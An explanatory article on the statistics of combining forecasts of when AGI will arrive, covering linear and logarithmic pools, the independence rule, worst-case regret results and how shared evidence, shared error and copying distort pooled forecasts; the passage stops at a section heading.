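# Pooling AGI forecasts when their dependence is unknown

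## What is the problem with pooling AGI forecasts whose dependence is unknown?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, but definitions vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel, uses a demanding one. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

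Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, and anyone planning around the date needs to combine them into one. Statisticians call this pooling and have proposed many rules for it. Which rule is right depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. AGI forecasters read the same papers, watch the same benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and read one another, so the overlap is probably large, but nobody has a way to measure it. *Probability forecasts and their combination* (Winkler, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) lists dependence among forecasters as a challenge for all kinds of combined forecasts. The problem is worse for AGI because the usual remedy relies on a track record, which AGI forecasts don't have.

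### Forecast distributions and how to judge them

A forecast distribution gives a probability for every possible arrival date, including the possibility that AGI never arrives. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecasts give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which leaves 40% for after 2065 or never. These figures are rough because they combine medians of separate answers. Choosing one date turns the distribution into a yes/no question, such as whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2035. Much of the theory of pooling concerns yes/no questions.

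A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. A forecast distribution is sharper the more concentrated it is, so one that puts most of its probability on a three-year span is sharper than one that spreads it over fifty years. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, state the general goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Checking calibration takes many events, so it can't be done using the arrival of AGI alone.

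Squared-error loss, also called the Brier score, is a penalty for a single forecast. A forecaster who gives an event probability p loses (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not, so a forecast of 60% loses 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Reporting your true belief always gives the lowest expected penalty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) contrasts this with a scheme that pays people the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that scheme, someone who believes 70% expects to earn 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming certainty.

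### Three forecasts and two answers

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70% for AGI by the end of 2035. Before looking at their separate evidence, all three would have said 40% (their prior). The calculations are easier in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The prior odds are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667.

| Forecaster | Probability | Odds | Odds divided by starting odds |
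|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| B | 60% | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| C | 70% | 2.33 | 3.50 |

The last column measures how strongly each forecaster's evidence favours AGI by 2035. For instance, C's evidence is 3.5 times as probable if AGI arrives by then as it is if AGI does not.

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that sum to one:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

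With equal weights it gives 60%. The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric average instead. For a yes/no event that means the geometric mean of the odds:

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₘ^wₘ

Here the odds multiply to 3.5, and the cube root is 1.518, which gives a pooled probability of 60.3%. For distributions over dates, the same rule raises each forecaster's probability density to that forecaster's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so that it integrates to one.

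The independence rule treats every forecast as separate evidence. It starts from the shared odds o₀ and multiplies in each forecaster's update:

o = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) × … × (oₘ/o₀)

With three forecasters, this equals the product of their odds divided by the square of the starting odds, because each forecast already includes the starting odds, which should count only once. The result is odds of 3.5/0.444 = 7.875, or a probability of 89%.

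So the same three forecasts yield 60% or 89%, depending only on the assumption about dependence. Neyman describes a generalised logarithmic pool that includes both methods. It raises each update in the last column of the table to a power w, which represents that assumption, then multiplies the results together and by the starting odds. Setting w to one third gives the geometric mean of odds, and setting it to one gives the independence rule.

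Neyman illustrates the choice with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two forecasters have to predict tomorrow's flip, and both start at 1/2. Each watches one flip today, sees heads, and moves to 2/3. The pooled forecast should stay at 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but rise to 3/4 if they watched different flips, because together they have then seen two heads. Their forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both. The cases differ in their information structure, which is the joint distribution of the true outcome and the evidence each forecaster sees.

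For the two separate flips of the coin, the independence rule gives odds of 2 × 2 = 4, or 80%, which is higher than the correct 3/4. The rule requires conditional independence, meaning that once the true outcome is known, one forecaster's evidence gives no further information about another's. Two flips of one coin don't meet this condition, because both are evidence about the coin's bias, and knowing tomorrow's result would remove only part of the uncertainty about that bias. AGI forecasters may well be in the same position. Two people with entirely different data may both be learning how fast algorithms improve, and knowing that AGI arrived by 2035 would not fully reveal that rate.

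Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out in *Every pooling rule has its world* when each rule gives exactly the correct probability. Averaging is exact when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. If one of the three forecasters has the right model of AI progress, and each is equally likely to be the one, the correct probability is 60%. The geometric mean is exact when the forecasts repeat the same evidence. Multiplying odds, with the correction for the starting probability, is exact when the forecasters are calibrated, start from that same probability and have conditionally independent evidence.

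None of these conditions quite fits the example. Three careful forecasters who started at 40% and saw identical evidence would all report the same number, so A, B and C must differ in something. If C has seen everything A and B have seen, and more, then the correct answer is C's 70%, but if A is the one who has seen everything, it is A's 50%.

The harm from choosing wrongly can be measured. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) compares a pooled forecast with the forecast of an ideal forecaster who has all the evidence and knows the information structure. Under squared-error loss, the expected extra penalty is the expected squared distance between the two forecasts. Using 60% where 89% is correct adds about 0.08 to the expected penalty, and so does the opposite mistake. Ignoring all three forecasters and saying 50% adds 0.15 if 89% is correct, but only 0.01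 if 60% is. A pooler who wrongly assumes independence can therefore do worse than someone who ignores the forecasters.

The choice of pooling rule won't affect every decision. Tammet and colleagues point out that pooling rules can agree on which side of 50% an answer falls while giving very different probabilities. Here, a ministry that acts above 50% would act under either rule, but if its threshold were 75%, it would act under only one of them.

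### Why nobody can estimate the correlations

Dependence between forecasters can be measured when they have a long record. Someone pooling inflation forecasts can collect each forecaster's past errors, calculate how strongly the errors move together, and give less weight to people whose errors duplicate those of others. This is not possible for AGI, which will arrive at most once. Even afterwards, each forecaster will have only one error on the question, and a correlation cannot be calculated from one observation. That error is not available yet, since both of the main questions about the date of general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are still open. Arieli and colleagues designed their model for one-off problems, in which the person pooling has no experience of the experts and no data on past outcomes. They note that the machine-learning literature on combining expert advice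 assumes repeated rounds and does not cover the case of a single round.

Forecasts are plentiful, but correlation between them can't stand in for correlation between their errors. If two forecasters' dates move together month after month, they may be relying on the same sources, or on different sources that both track the truth. Even evidence that is independent conditional on the outcome produces correlated forecasts, because each forecaster's evidence depends on that outcome. Telling the two cases apart requires holding the outcome fixed, and nobody knows the outcome.

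Another substitute is the record on questions that have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on geopolitical questions) answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Only 38 of the questions have known outcomes, and only some of those 38 concern AI. The 169 people form more than 14,000 pairs, and 38 outcomes are far too few to estimate a correlation for each pair. A statistician could get further by estimating one average correlation instead.

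The bigger doubt is whether errors on short-range questions carry over to a long-range one. In the same tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk. This is only indirect evidence about how errors correlate, but it gives some reason for caution about applying correlations measured on benchmark scores to AGI. A similar gap exists for automated forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds.

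### Shared evidence, shared error and copying

People often call AGI forecasts "correlated" without saying in what way, and a cure for one kind of correlation may do nothing for another.

Forecasters share evidence when they have learned from the same facts. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought AI able to replace a company's human researchers would more likely than not arrive in 2027. The biggest single influence on their forecasts was a report by the evaluation group METR on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. Each author is right to use that report, but anyone who multiplies their odds together counts it once per author instead of once. Redundancy is the extent to which one forecaster's evidence repeats another's.

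Forecasters share an error when they are all wrong in the same direction, whatever they have read. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same over the following years, with superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public all expecting slower progress than the previous 18 months had brought. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Most of these misses stem from a single fast stretch of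 progress, so they are not independent, and they are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than their number suggests.

Forecasters can make the same errors even when they rely on different facts. Todd blames some of his own misses on splitting the difference between an older, slower trend and the faster one since 2024, a habit that people with quite different data could share. Selection can also cause shared errors. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, suggests that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, which might bias the whole crowd towards early dates.

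Averaging leaves a shared error unchanged, and the independence rule compounds it. Suppose A, B and C each report half the odds that their evidence justifies. The geometric mean of their odds is then also half what it should be, so the pooled forecast is 60% when it should be 75%. Under the independence rule, the three halvings multiply, and the pooled odds are an eighth of what they should be.

A pooling rule's good record does not always show whether forecasters are repeating the same evidence or exaggerating independent evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that, for two forecasters who start at 50%, the geometric mean of odds is exactly right if both repeat the same evidence, or if they have independent evidence and both report log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) twice as large as they should be.

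A forecaster copies by using another's number as a guide, with or without seeing the reasons behind it. Metaculus publicly displays its crowd's median date for the first general AI system, November 2030, but the figure doesn't show how many of the roughly 1,900 forecasters moved towards it. A copied forecast adds no evidence and repeats any error in the original. Suppose B had no evidence of their own and reported 60% by splitting the difference between A and C. Even if A and C have conditionally independent evidence, there are only two real updates, so the correct pooled odds are 0.667 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 3.5, or 78% instead of 89%. If B admits to copying, the pooler can drop B's forecast. More often, a forecaster has seen the crowd's number and then thought hard about the question, and could not say how much of the resulting forecast is their own.

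## What can any pooling rule guarantee when the dependence is unrestricted?

Shared evidence, shared error and copying call for different corrections. A pooler who can't tell them apart might look for a rule that does tolerably well in every case. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how good such a rule can be. If the forecasters' evidence may be related in any way, no rule has a better guarantee than ignoring everyone and saying 50%. The guarantee improves a lot when the pooler can rule out some kinds of dependence, but a pooler can easily misjudge which kinds a given fact rules out. For example, knowing that all the forecasters use the same sources doesn't rule out any.

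### Worst-case regret

A pooling rule's regret is its expected penalty minus the ideal forecaster's. Regret depends on the information structure, which the pooler doesn't know. Arieli and colleagues therefore judge a rule by its highest regret across all the structures the pooler considers possible. The minimax rule is the one whose highest regret is lowest. They treat the problem as a game in which the pooler picks a rule and an opponent picks the structure that maximizes that rule's regret.

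Under squared-error loss, the square root of the regret gives the typical gap between the pooled forecast and the ideal one. A regret of 0.0225 means a gap of 15 percentage points, 0.0625 a gap of 25 and 0.25 a gap of 50. Always forecasting 50% has a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, since (1 − 0.5)² = 0.5² = 0.25. The ideal forecaster's penalty can't be below zero, so the regret of this constant forecast is never above 0.25. A pooling rule that can't guarantee a lower regret has no better worst-case guarantee than ignoring the forecasters and always saying 50%.

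### Why nothing beats a constant 50%

Arieli and colleagues prove that no rule guarantees less than 0.25 when the structure is unrestricted. The proof uses only two experts and a yes/no event. Each expert sees a private signal, either 0 or 1, and the event happens if the two signals differ (an "exclusive or", or XOR).

| Expert 1's signal | Expert 2's signal | Does the event happen? | Probability |
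|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 1/4 |

Suppose expert 1 sees a 0. Expert 2's signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so expert 1 says 50%, and would say the same after seeing a 1. Expert 2 is in the same position, so the pooler receives 50% and 50% every time. A rule that uses only the forecasts must then give the same answer every time, say q. Since the event happens half the time, the expected penalty is

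½(1 − q)² + ½q² = ¼ + (q − ½)²

which is never below 0.25. The ideal forecaster sees both signals, always knows the outcome and loses nothing. Every rule therefore has a regret of at least 0.25 in this case, while a constant 50% never has more than 0.25 in any case.

The two experts' signals are independent, but they are dependent given the outcome. If the event happened and expert 1 saw a 0, for example, expert 2 must have seen a 1. Someone who measured the correlation between the signals would find none, and would learn nothing about how to pool the forecasts.

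Arieli and colleagues also compare the pooler with a weaker and perhaps fairer benchmark, a person who knows the information structure but sees only the forecasts, not the raw evidence. They tilt the example slightly, so that the experts say 50.5% or 49.5% depending on their signals, and add a mirror image. Matching forecasts mean that the event will happen in one version and that it won't in the other. Someone who knows which version applies can infer the outcome from the forecasts. The pooler doesn't know which version applies, and still can't guarantee a regret below 0.25.

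Knowing how often each expert gives each probability doesn't help either. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) assume that the pooler knows this. With unrestricted dependence the figure stays at 0.25, because the experts in the XOR example always say 50%, and knowing that doesn't help the pooler.

A constant 50% is also useless as a forecast of dates. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 would be saying that it can't arrive in between. A constant 50% is calibrated only if half of the events happen. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, point out that much of this literature optimises the pooled forecast for a loss or a worst case without requiring calibration. They instead combine calibrated experts into a new calibrated forecaster. Suppose there are three equally likely situations.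 One expert says 30% in the first two and 70% in the third, and another says 10% in the first and 60% in the other two. If both are calibrated, the chance in the second situation must be 50%, so the pooler can build a forecaster who says 10%, 50% and 70%. The pooler has to know what each expert would say in each situation, and nobody knows that for a one-off event like AGI.

### What restrictions buy

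The table gives the lowest worst-case regret that any rule can reach under various assumptions, using results from Arieli and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues. The pooler knows the experts' starting probability only in the last row.

| What the pooler can assume | Lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| One of two experts knows everything the other knows | 0.0225 |
| Two experts have conditionally independent evidence | 0.0225 to 0.0226 |
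| Two experts have evidence that is independent given a hidden condition | 0.0234 to 0.0255 |
| Very many experts have conditionally independent evidence | close to 0.25 |
| Experts have conditionally independent evidence and a known starting probability | 0 |

When one expert knows everything the other knows, the difficulty is working out which expert is better informed. Suppose one expert has no evidence and says 50%, while the other has learned the outcome and says 0% or 100%. A simple average is then 25 points from the truth, for a regret of 0.0625, which is the worst case for averaging. Following whichever forecast is further from 50% gives the right answer in this example but can do worse than averaging in others. Arieli and colleagues construct a case in which the less informed expert sometimes says 20% when the better informed one says 70%, and this rule's regret is at least 0.071.

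The best rule is a compromise that weights each forecast p by 1/(p(1 − p)), or by the square root of that if the forecasts are more than 40 points apart. Forecasts near 0% or 100% get more weight, and a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% gets all of it. These weights depend only on the forecasts, unlike minimum-variance weights, which require estimates of the experts' errors. For A's 50% and C's 70% in the earlier example, the rule gives 60.9%, close to their 60% average because neither forecast is extreme.

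No rule can guarantee less than 0.0225, because the experts may say 19% and 81% with nothing to show which of them knows more. The pooler's best answer is then 50%, which is 30.9 points from the better informed forecast. The opponent can make this happen 23.6% of the time, so the average squared distance is at least 0.236 × 0.309², or about 0.0225.

If the experts' evidence is conditionally independent, the pooler still needs to know their shared prior. Suppose both experts give 50%. If their prior was 19%, each has seen evidence for the event, and combining that evidence should give 81%. With a prior of 81%, the combined probability should be 19%. The pooler again has to give 50%, and the same arithmetic gives 0.0225.

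Arieli and colleagues suggest guessing that the experts started at the average of their two forecasts, then applying the independence rule, which guarantees 0.0260. Chen and colleagues do better with a simpler formula:

o = (o₁ × o₂)^0.5168

This rule guarantees 0.0226, almost the lowest figure possible. The geometric mean of odds, which suits repeated evidence, has the same form with a power of 0.5, so a very similar rule is also safe when two experts have independent evidence and an unknown starting point. For A and C the formula gives 60.8%. The correct answer for independent evidence and a known start of 40% is 78%, so not knowing the start makes the pooled forecast much more cautious.

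The row about a hidden condition may fit AGI better. Chen and colleagues model experts who learn about a condition that only sets the chance of the event, such as the rate at which algorithms improve. The condition takes one of two values, unknown to the pooler. Even if the pooler knows the starting probability, the independence rule has a worst-case regret of 0.0403. A version that gives less weight to both the forecasts and the starting probability lowers this to 0.0228.

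One might expect a large crowd to do better than two experts, but if the starting probability is unknown, the guarantee gets worse. Imagine a huge crowd in which three quarters of people say 75% and the rest say 25%, all with conditionally independent evidence of the same quality. If they started at 50%, this pattern appears only when the event is going to happen. If they started at 70%, it appears only when the event is not going to happen, because otherwise even more of them would have said 75%. An ideal forecaster who knows the starting point is therefore nearly certain, while the pooler can't tell yes from no. Arieli and colleagues chain many such cases together and prove that with n experts the regret is at least

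1/4 − 3√(log n / n)

This bound rises above zero only at about 1,000 experts, so it doesn't show that a panel of ten is hopeless. For 1,900 experts, roughly the number who have forecast the first general AI on Metaculus, it is about 0.06. The result does show that adding forecasters can't make up for not knowing where they started.

### The best single source

Regret measures a rule against an ideal forecaster. A max-min approach instead means choosing the strategy with the highest expected payoff in the worst case. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) applies this approach to a decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is on its own but not how the sources are correlated.

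In their example, a health agency must decide which patients get a new Covid treatment. Half the patients have Covid and half have flu. Treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. Separate studies have measured two symptoms, but no study has measured both together.

| | Has a cough | Has no fever |
|---|---|---|
| Covid patients | 90% | 50% |
| Flu patients | 50% | 10% |

Treating everyone who coughs is worth ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient, and treating everyone without a fever is worth ½(0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5. Both figures hold whatever the correlation between the two symptoms, because each guideline uses only one of them.

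Compared with using cough alone, using both symptoms could gain the agency 0.25 but could also lose it 1. If the symptoms were conditionally independent, the best guideline would be to treat everyone except people with a fever and no cough, which would be worth 8.75. But all the Covid patients without a fever might also cough, in which case the guideline would reach 90% of Covid patients, the same as cough alone. The flu patients who cough might also be different people from those without a fever, in which case the guideline would treat 60% of flu patients. If both were true, it would be worth only ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.6 × 20) = 7.5.

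De Oliveira and colleagues prove that no guideline guarantees more than 8.5. A single correlation is enough to show this here, one in which every patient without a fever also coughs. That correlation is consistent with both studies.

| Symptoms | Share of Covid patients | Share of flu patients | Chance of Covid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, no fever | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Cough and fever | 40% | 40% | 50% |
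| Fever, no cough | 10% | 50% | 17% |

Treatment is worthwhile when the chance of Covid is above 40%, so even an agency that knew this table would treat exactly the patients who cough. A patient's temperature gives the agency some information, but it never changes the decision.

The general proof is geometric. Each guideline is a point whose coordinates are the share of Covid patients and the share of flu patients it treats. For each source, the guidelines that use it alone fill a polygon. Under the least favourable correlation, all the sources together allow only the points in the smallest convex shape that contains every polygon. The payoff is linear in the two shares, so it is highest at a corner of this shape, and each corner belongs to one source's polygon. So with two outcomes and two actions, the decision-maker should follow the source that is best on its own and ignore the others.

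The ministry that acts only above a 75% chance of AGI by 2035 faces such a problem. None of A, B and C is above 75%, so the ministry should wait whichever of them is the best source. De Oliveira and colleagues show more generally that, with two outcomes, there is always an optimal max-min strategy that is no more extreme than the most extreme individual recommendation.

An agency with more actions to choose from can benefit from more sources. Suppose it has a conservative treatment worth 0 to everyone, an intermediate one worth 30 to Covid patients and −20 to flu patients, and an aggressive one worth 50 and −50. De Oliveira and colleagues split the choice into two steps, from conservative to intermediate and from intermediate to aggressive, and use the best source for each, which is cough for the first step and fever for the second. A patient with a cough and no fever gets the aggressive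 treatment, a patient with both symptoms or neither gets the intermediate one, and a patient with a fever and no cough gets the conservative one. This guarantees 12, compared with 10 for either symptom alone. With two outcomes, an agency choosing among n actions never needs more than n − 1 sources, however many are available.

Forecasts of dates involve more than two outcomes, such as AGI before 2030, between 2030 and 2045, or later. No single correlation is then worst for every decision, and even a yes/no decision may need several sources. De Oliveira and colleagues give an example in which neither source alone would ever change the decision, but the two together reveal the outcome. Using both raises the guaranteed payoff from 1.1 to 2. The guaranteed payoff would stay at 1.1 if each source passed on only a recommendation, which is a reason to collect whole distributions from AGI forecasters.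 The best strategy still divides the problem into parts and gives each part to the source that handles it best. One forecaster might settle whether to prepare for AGI within three years, and another whether to plan for AGI being decades away.

This is difficult to use for AGI for two reasons. First, De Oliveira and colleagues choose the strategy before any signals arrive, which suits a guideline for many patients. They say that for a one-off problem it may be more natural to consider the worst correlation after seeing the signals, and someone pooling published AGI forecasts would have to do that. The second and larger difficulty is that the pooler must know which source is best. The theorem for two outcomes and two actions still holds if the pooler has only a range of possible reliabilities for each source, and the best source is then the one with the best worst case. But without a track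 record, even that range is a matter of judgement.

### When no source stands out

A pooler who has no reason to rank the forecasters can treat them as equally reliable. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues) studies this case for yes/no decisions, where the decision-maker knows how reliable the agents are but not how their recommendations are correlated. Picking one agent at random and following its recommendation always gives the best guaranteed payoff, because no agent is more reliable than the others. With enough agents, it is also the only rule that minimises worst-case regret, although with two agents another rule can achieve lower worst-case regret.

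Majority voting can do much worse than following a randomly chosen agent. Suppose that each of many agents is right 60% of the time. They might all be right together 20% of the time, with just under half of them right in the remaining cases. The majority would then be right only 20% of the time, while a randomly chosen agent would be right 60% of the time. A pooler who needs a probability rather than a decision can average the forecasts, which under squared-error loss never has a higher expected penalty than picking one at random.

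### Why a common origin rules nothing out

People who pool AGI forecasts often know something about the dependence, namely that the forecasters all draw on the same papers and benchmarks. De Oliveira and colleagues show that this knowledge doesn't exclude strange cases like XOR. Even if every source derives from one common origin and adds its own independent noise, any correlation among the sources is possible.

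Their proof starts with any joint distribution of the sources' signals and defines the common origin as a document that lists every signal. Each source reads its own entry and passes it on without noise. In the XOR example, the document contains two digits, and each expert reads a different one. The experts now have a common origin, but the worst case is as bad as before.

The claim that forecasters "all read the same things" is too vague to limit how wrong their pooled forecast can be. To set a limit, the pooler would have to choose and defend a number for how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, or for how far it may depart from conditional independence.

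Knowing exactly how signals are correlated within separate groups is more useful. De Oliveira and colleagues show that a pooler who knows this can treat each group as a single source. People who co-wrote one timelines report might form such a group. The method fails if the groups overlap.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

A middle case between unrestricted dependence and exact assumptions is to assume that each new piece of evidence adds less than the one before. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, call such evidence substitutes. The signals in the XOR example are the opposite, complements, because each is useless without the other.

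Neyman and Roughgarden show that the obvious definition of substitutes is too weak. It requires only that an extra signal reduce the expected error by no more when more signals are already available. Their counterexample uses a method from cryptography for splitting a secret among k people. Someone announces a random number r between 1 and k. Any r experts can work out the answer together, but any smaller group knows nothing about it. Averaged over r, each extra expert reduces the expected error by the same amount, so the example satisfies the definition. But unless r is 1, every expert reports the starting value, and the pooler learns nothing.

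They therefore use a stricter condition, projective substitutes. Take two groups of experts, A and B, and let D(A, B) be the expected squared error when group A predicts the forecast that group B would make. Then give both groups the signal of one more expert, i. The condition is that this never makes the prediction worse:

D(A ∪ {i}, B ∪ {i}) ≤ D(A, B)

XOR fails the test. At first each expert knows that the other will say 50%, so the error is zero. If expert 2 then learns expert 1's signal, expert 2 knows the outcome, but expert 1 can only guess what expert 2 will say, so the error rises to 0.25.

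Neyman and Roughgarden measure how much an ideal forecaster would improve on stating the starting value, and score a rule by the share of that improvement it achieves. The table shows the share each rule guarantees under projective substitutes.

| Number of experts | Random expert | Average | Average moved away from a known starting value | Limit for any rule without the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
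| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 | 0.706 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 | 0.360 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 | 0.265 |

Averaging beats a random expert either because the forecasts differ a lot, so averaging cancels much of their error, or because they are similar, in which case the condition implies that each is already fairly accurate. For five experts, the average guarantees 0.336. No rule that ignores the starting value can guarantee more than 0.360, so a more complex rule of that kind could raise the guarantee by at most 0.024.

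Knowing the starting value helps more. The pooler can then multiply the distance between the average and the starting value by a fixed factor, which forecasters call extremizing. With five experts, this guarantees 0.412. The factor that Neyman and Roughgarden recommend depends on the number of experts and approaches √3, about 1.73, as experts are added. A factor of 1.73 would move the average of A, B and C from 60% to 75%, since their starting value was 40%.

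No single factor for scaling the average forecast suits both identical and independent signals. Suppose the quantity is the sum of five signals, each averaging zero. If the signals are independent, each of five experts knows one and forecasts its value, so the average forecast is a fifth of the total and the right factor is 5. If the signals are identical, each expert can work out the total, and the right factor is 1. The best compromise is 5/3, which overshoots by two thirds when the signals are identical and reaches only a third of the total when they are independent. It captures 56% of the possible improvement in both cases. For k experts, the most that any fixed factor can guarantee is 4k/(k + 1)² of the possible improvement. This guarantee shrinks as k grows because the right factor could be anything from 1, if the experts all repeat one opinion, to k, if each has separate evidence.

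These results apply to the probability of AGI by a given date, but not directly to an average arrival date, which doesn't exist if AGI may never arrive.

### Are the worst cases realistic for AGI?

The natural objection to the XOR result is that AGI forecasters' evidence is nothing like the evidence in that example. A steeper benchmark trend points towards an earlier date whatever else the reader knows. Also, one conversation between the experts in the XOR example would settle the question. AGI forecasters publish their reasoning and constantly read one another, so few pairs of facts like that should remain uncombined for long.

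This is a good reason not to answer 50%, but complementary evidence does exist. One person may know how much computing power AGI would require, and another how quickly companies will be able to buy it. Together, these facts are much stronger evidence about the date than either is alone. Public discussion combines such facts only if they are public, and companies keep some of the best evidence private. So excluding complementary evidence altogether would be wrong, though it is reasonable to think it plays a small part.

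Excluding complements still leaves most of the uncertainty. Under projective substitutes, averaging five experts' forecasts guarantees only a third of the possible improvement. The result for large crowds holds even without complements. It assumes independent experts of equal quality and a pooler who doesn't know what probability they started from, which is realistic for AGI forecasting. Few forecasters publish the probability they would have given before seeing their evidence, and they probably wouldn't agree on it. An unknown starting probability is therefore a more serious problem than XOR for someone pooling AGI forecasts, and asking forecasters to state theirs is an easy way to reduce it.

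## Why does averaging guard against double counting, and what does it lose?

Averaging guards against double counting because identical forecasts don't make the average more confident. If ten people submit the same forecast distribution, any weighted average of the ten is that same distribution, whether they worked separately or copied one another. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022), a review of pooling methods, lists this as a property that a pooler might reasonably demand. The independence rule lacks this property, so if ten forecasters all start at 40% and move to 60%, it gives a pooled probability of more than 99.9%.

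If the ten people do have separate evidence, averaging their forecasts discards most of it. The size of the loss depends on how much their evidence overlaps, so someone who can't measure the overlap can't tell how much is lost.

### How wide is an averaged forecast?

Drawing a date from the linear pool is the same as picking forecaster i with probability wᵢ and then drawing a date from that person's distribution. If the distribution has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² (the square of its standard deviation), the average squared date is the sum of wᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²). Subtracting the square of the pooled mean μ leaves

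variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the forecasters' average variance, and the second is the spread of their means. The second can't be negative, so disagreement can only widen the pool, and the pool's variance is never below the average variance, however many forecasters there are. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that the pool loses sharpness as the forecasts become more diverse.

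The logarithmic pool and quantile averaging also return a unanimous forecast unchanged, but they don't add the spread of the means. Normal distributions show this most easily. Raising a normal density to the power wᵢ divides its variance by wᵢ, and multiplying normal densities adds up their precisions (one divided by the variance). The logarithmic pool therefore has

1/σ² = Σ wᵢ/σᵢ²

Because the weights sum to one, the result is an average of the forecasts' precisions. Setting every weight to one instead gives their total, which is what the independence rule gives with a flat prior (every date equally likely before the evidence).

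If each forecaster's distribution over dates is normal, forecaster i reaches a given cumulative probability at μᵢ + σᵢz, where z is the same for everyone. Quantile averaging takes the weighted average of these dates, which is μ + (Σ wᵢσᵢ)z, where μ is the weighted average of the means. The pool is therefore normal too, and its standard deviation is the weighted average of the forecasters' standard deviations. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) gives the general rule that if the forecasts differ only in position and width, quantile averaging preserves their common shape and is sharper than the linear pool.

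Suppose three forecasters have normal distributions for the arrival of AGI, with means of 2032, 2035 and 2041 and a standard deviation of 5 years each. Normal distributions simplify the arithmetic, though real forecasts have a long late tail and some probability of "never". The average variance is 25. The means lie 4, 1 and 5 years from their average of 2036, so their variance is (16 + 1 + 25)/3 = 14. The linear pool's variance is the sum of the two, 39, and its standard deviation is 6.2 years.

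| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2036 | 6.2 years | 2028 to 2044 |
| Logarithmic pool | 2036 | 5.0 years | 2030 to 2042 |
| Quantile averaging | 2036 | 5.0 years | 2030 to 2042 |
| Independence rule, flat prior | 2036 | 2.9 years | 2032 to 2040 |

The logarithmic pool and quantile averaging match here only because the three forecasters are equally confident. If two forecasters have the same mean but standard deviations of 2 and 10 years, the pooled standard deviation is 7.2 years with the linear pool, 6 with quantile averaging and 2.8 with the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool stays close to the more confident forecaster, whether or not that confidence is justified.

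### Copies still shift the average

Suppose a fourth person copies the forecaster whose mean is 2041. With equal weights, the pooled mean moves from 2036 to 2037.25 under every rule in the table. The independence rule also produces a more confident forecast, with the standard deviation falling from 2.9 years to 2.5. The standard deviation stays at 5 years for the logarithmic pool and quantile averaging, and rises slightly to 6.3 for the linear pool.

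Averaging therefore prevents false sharpening but not over-representation. With enough copies of a forecast, the mean approaches 2041 and the linear pool's standard deviation falls towards 5, because the people who disagree have almost no weight. A crowd has this problem when many of its members have adopted the dates of one well-known report.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts isn't calibrated

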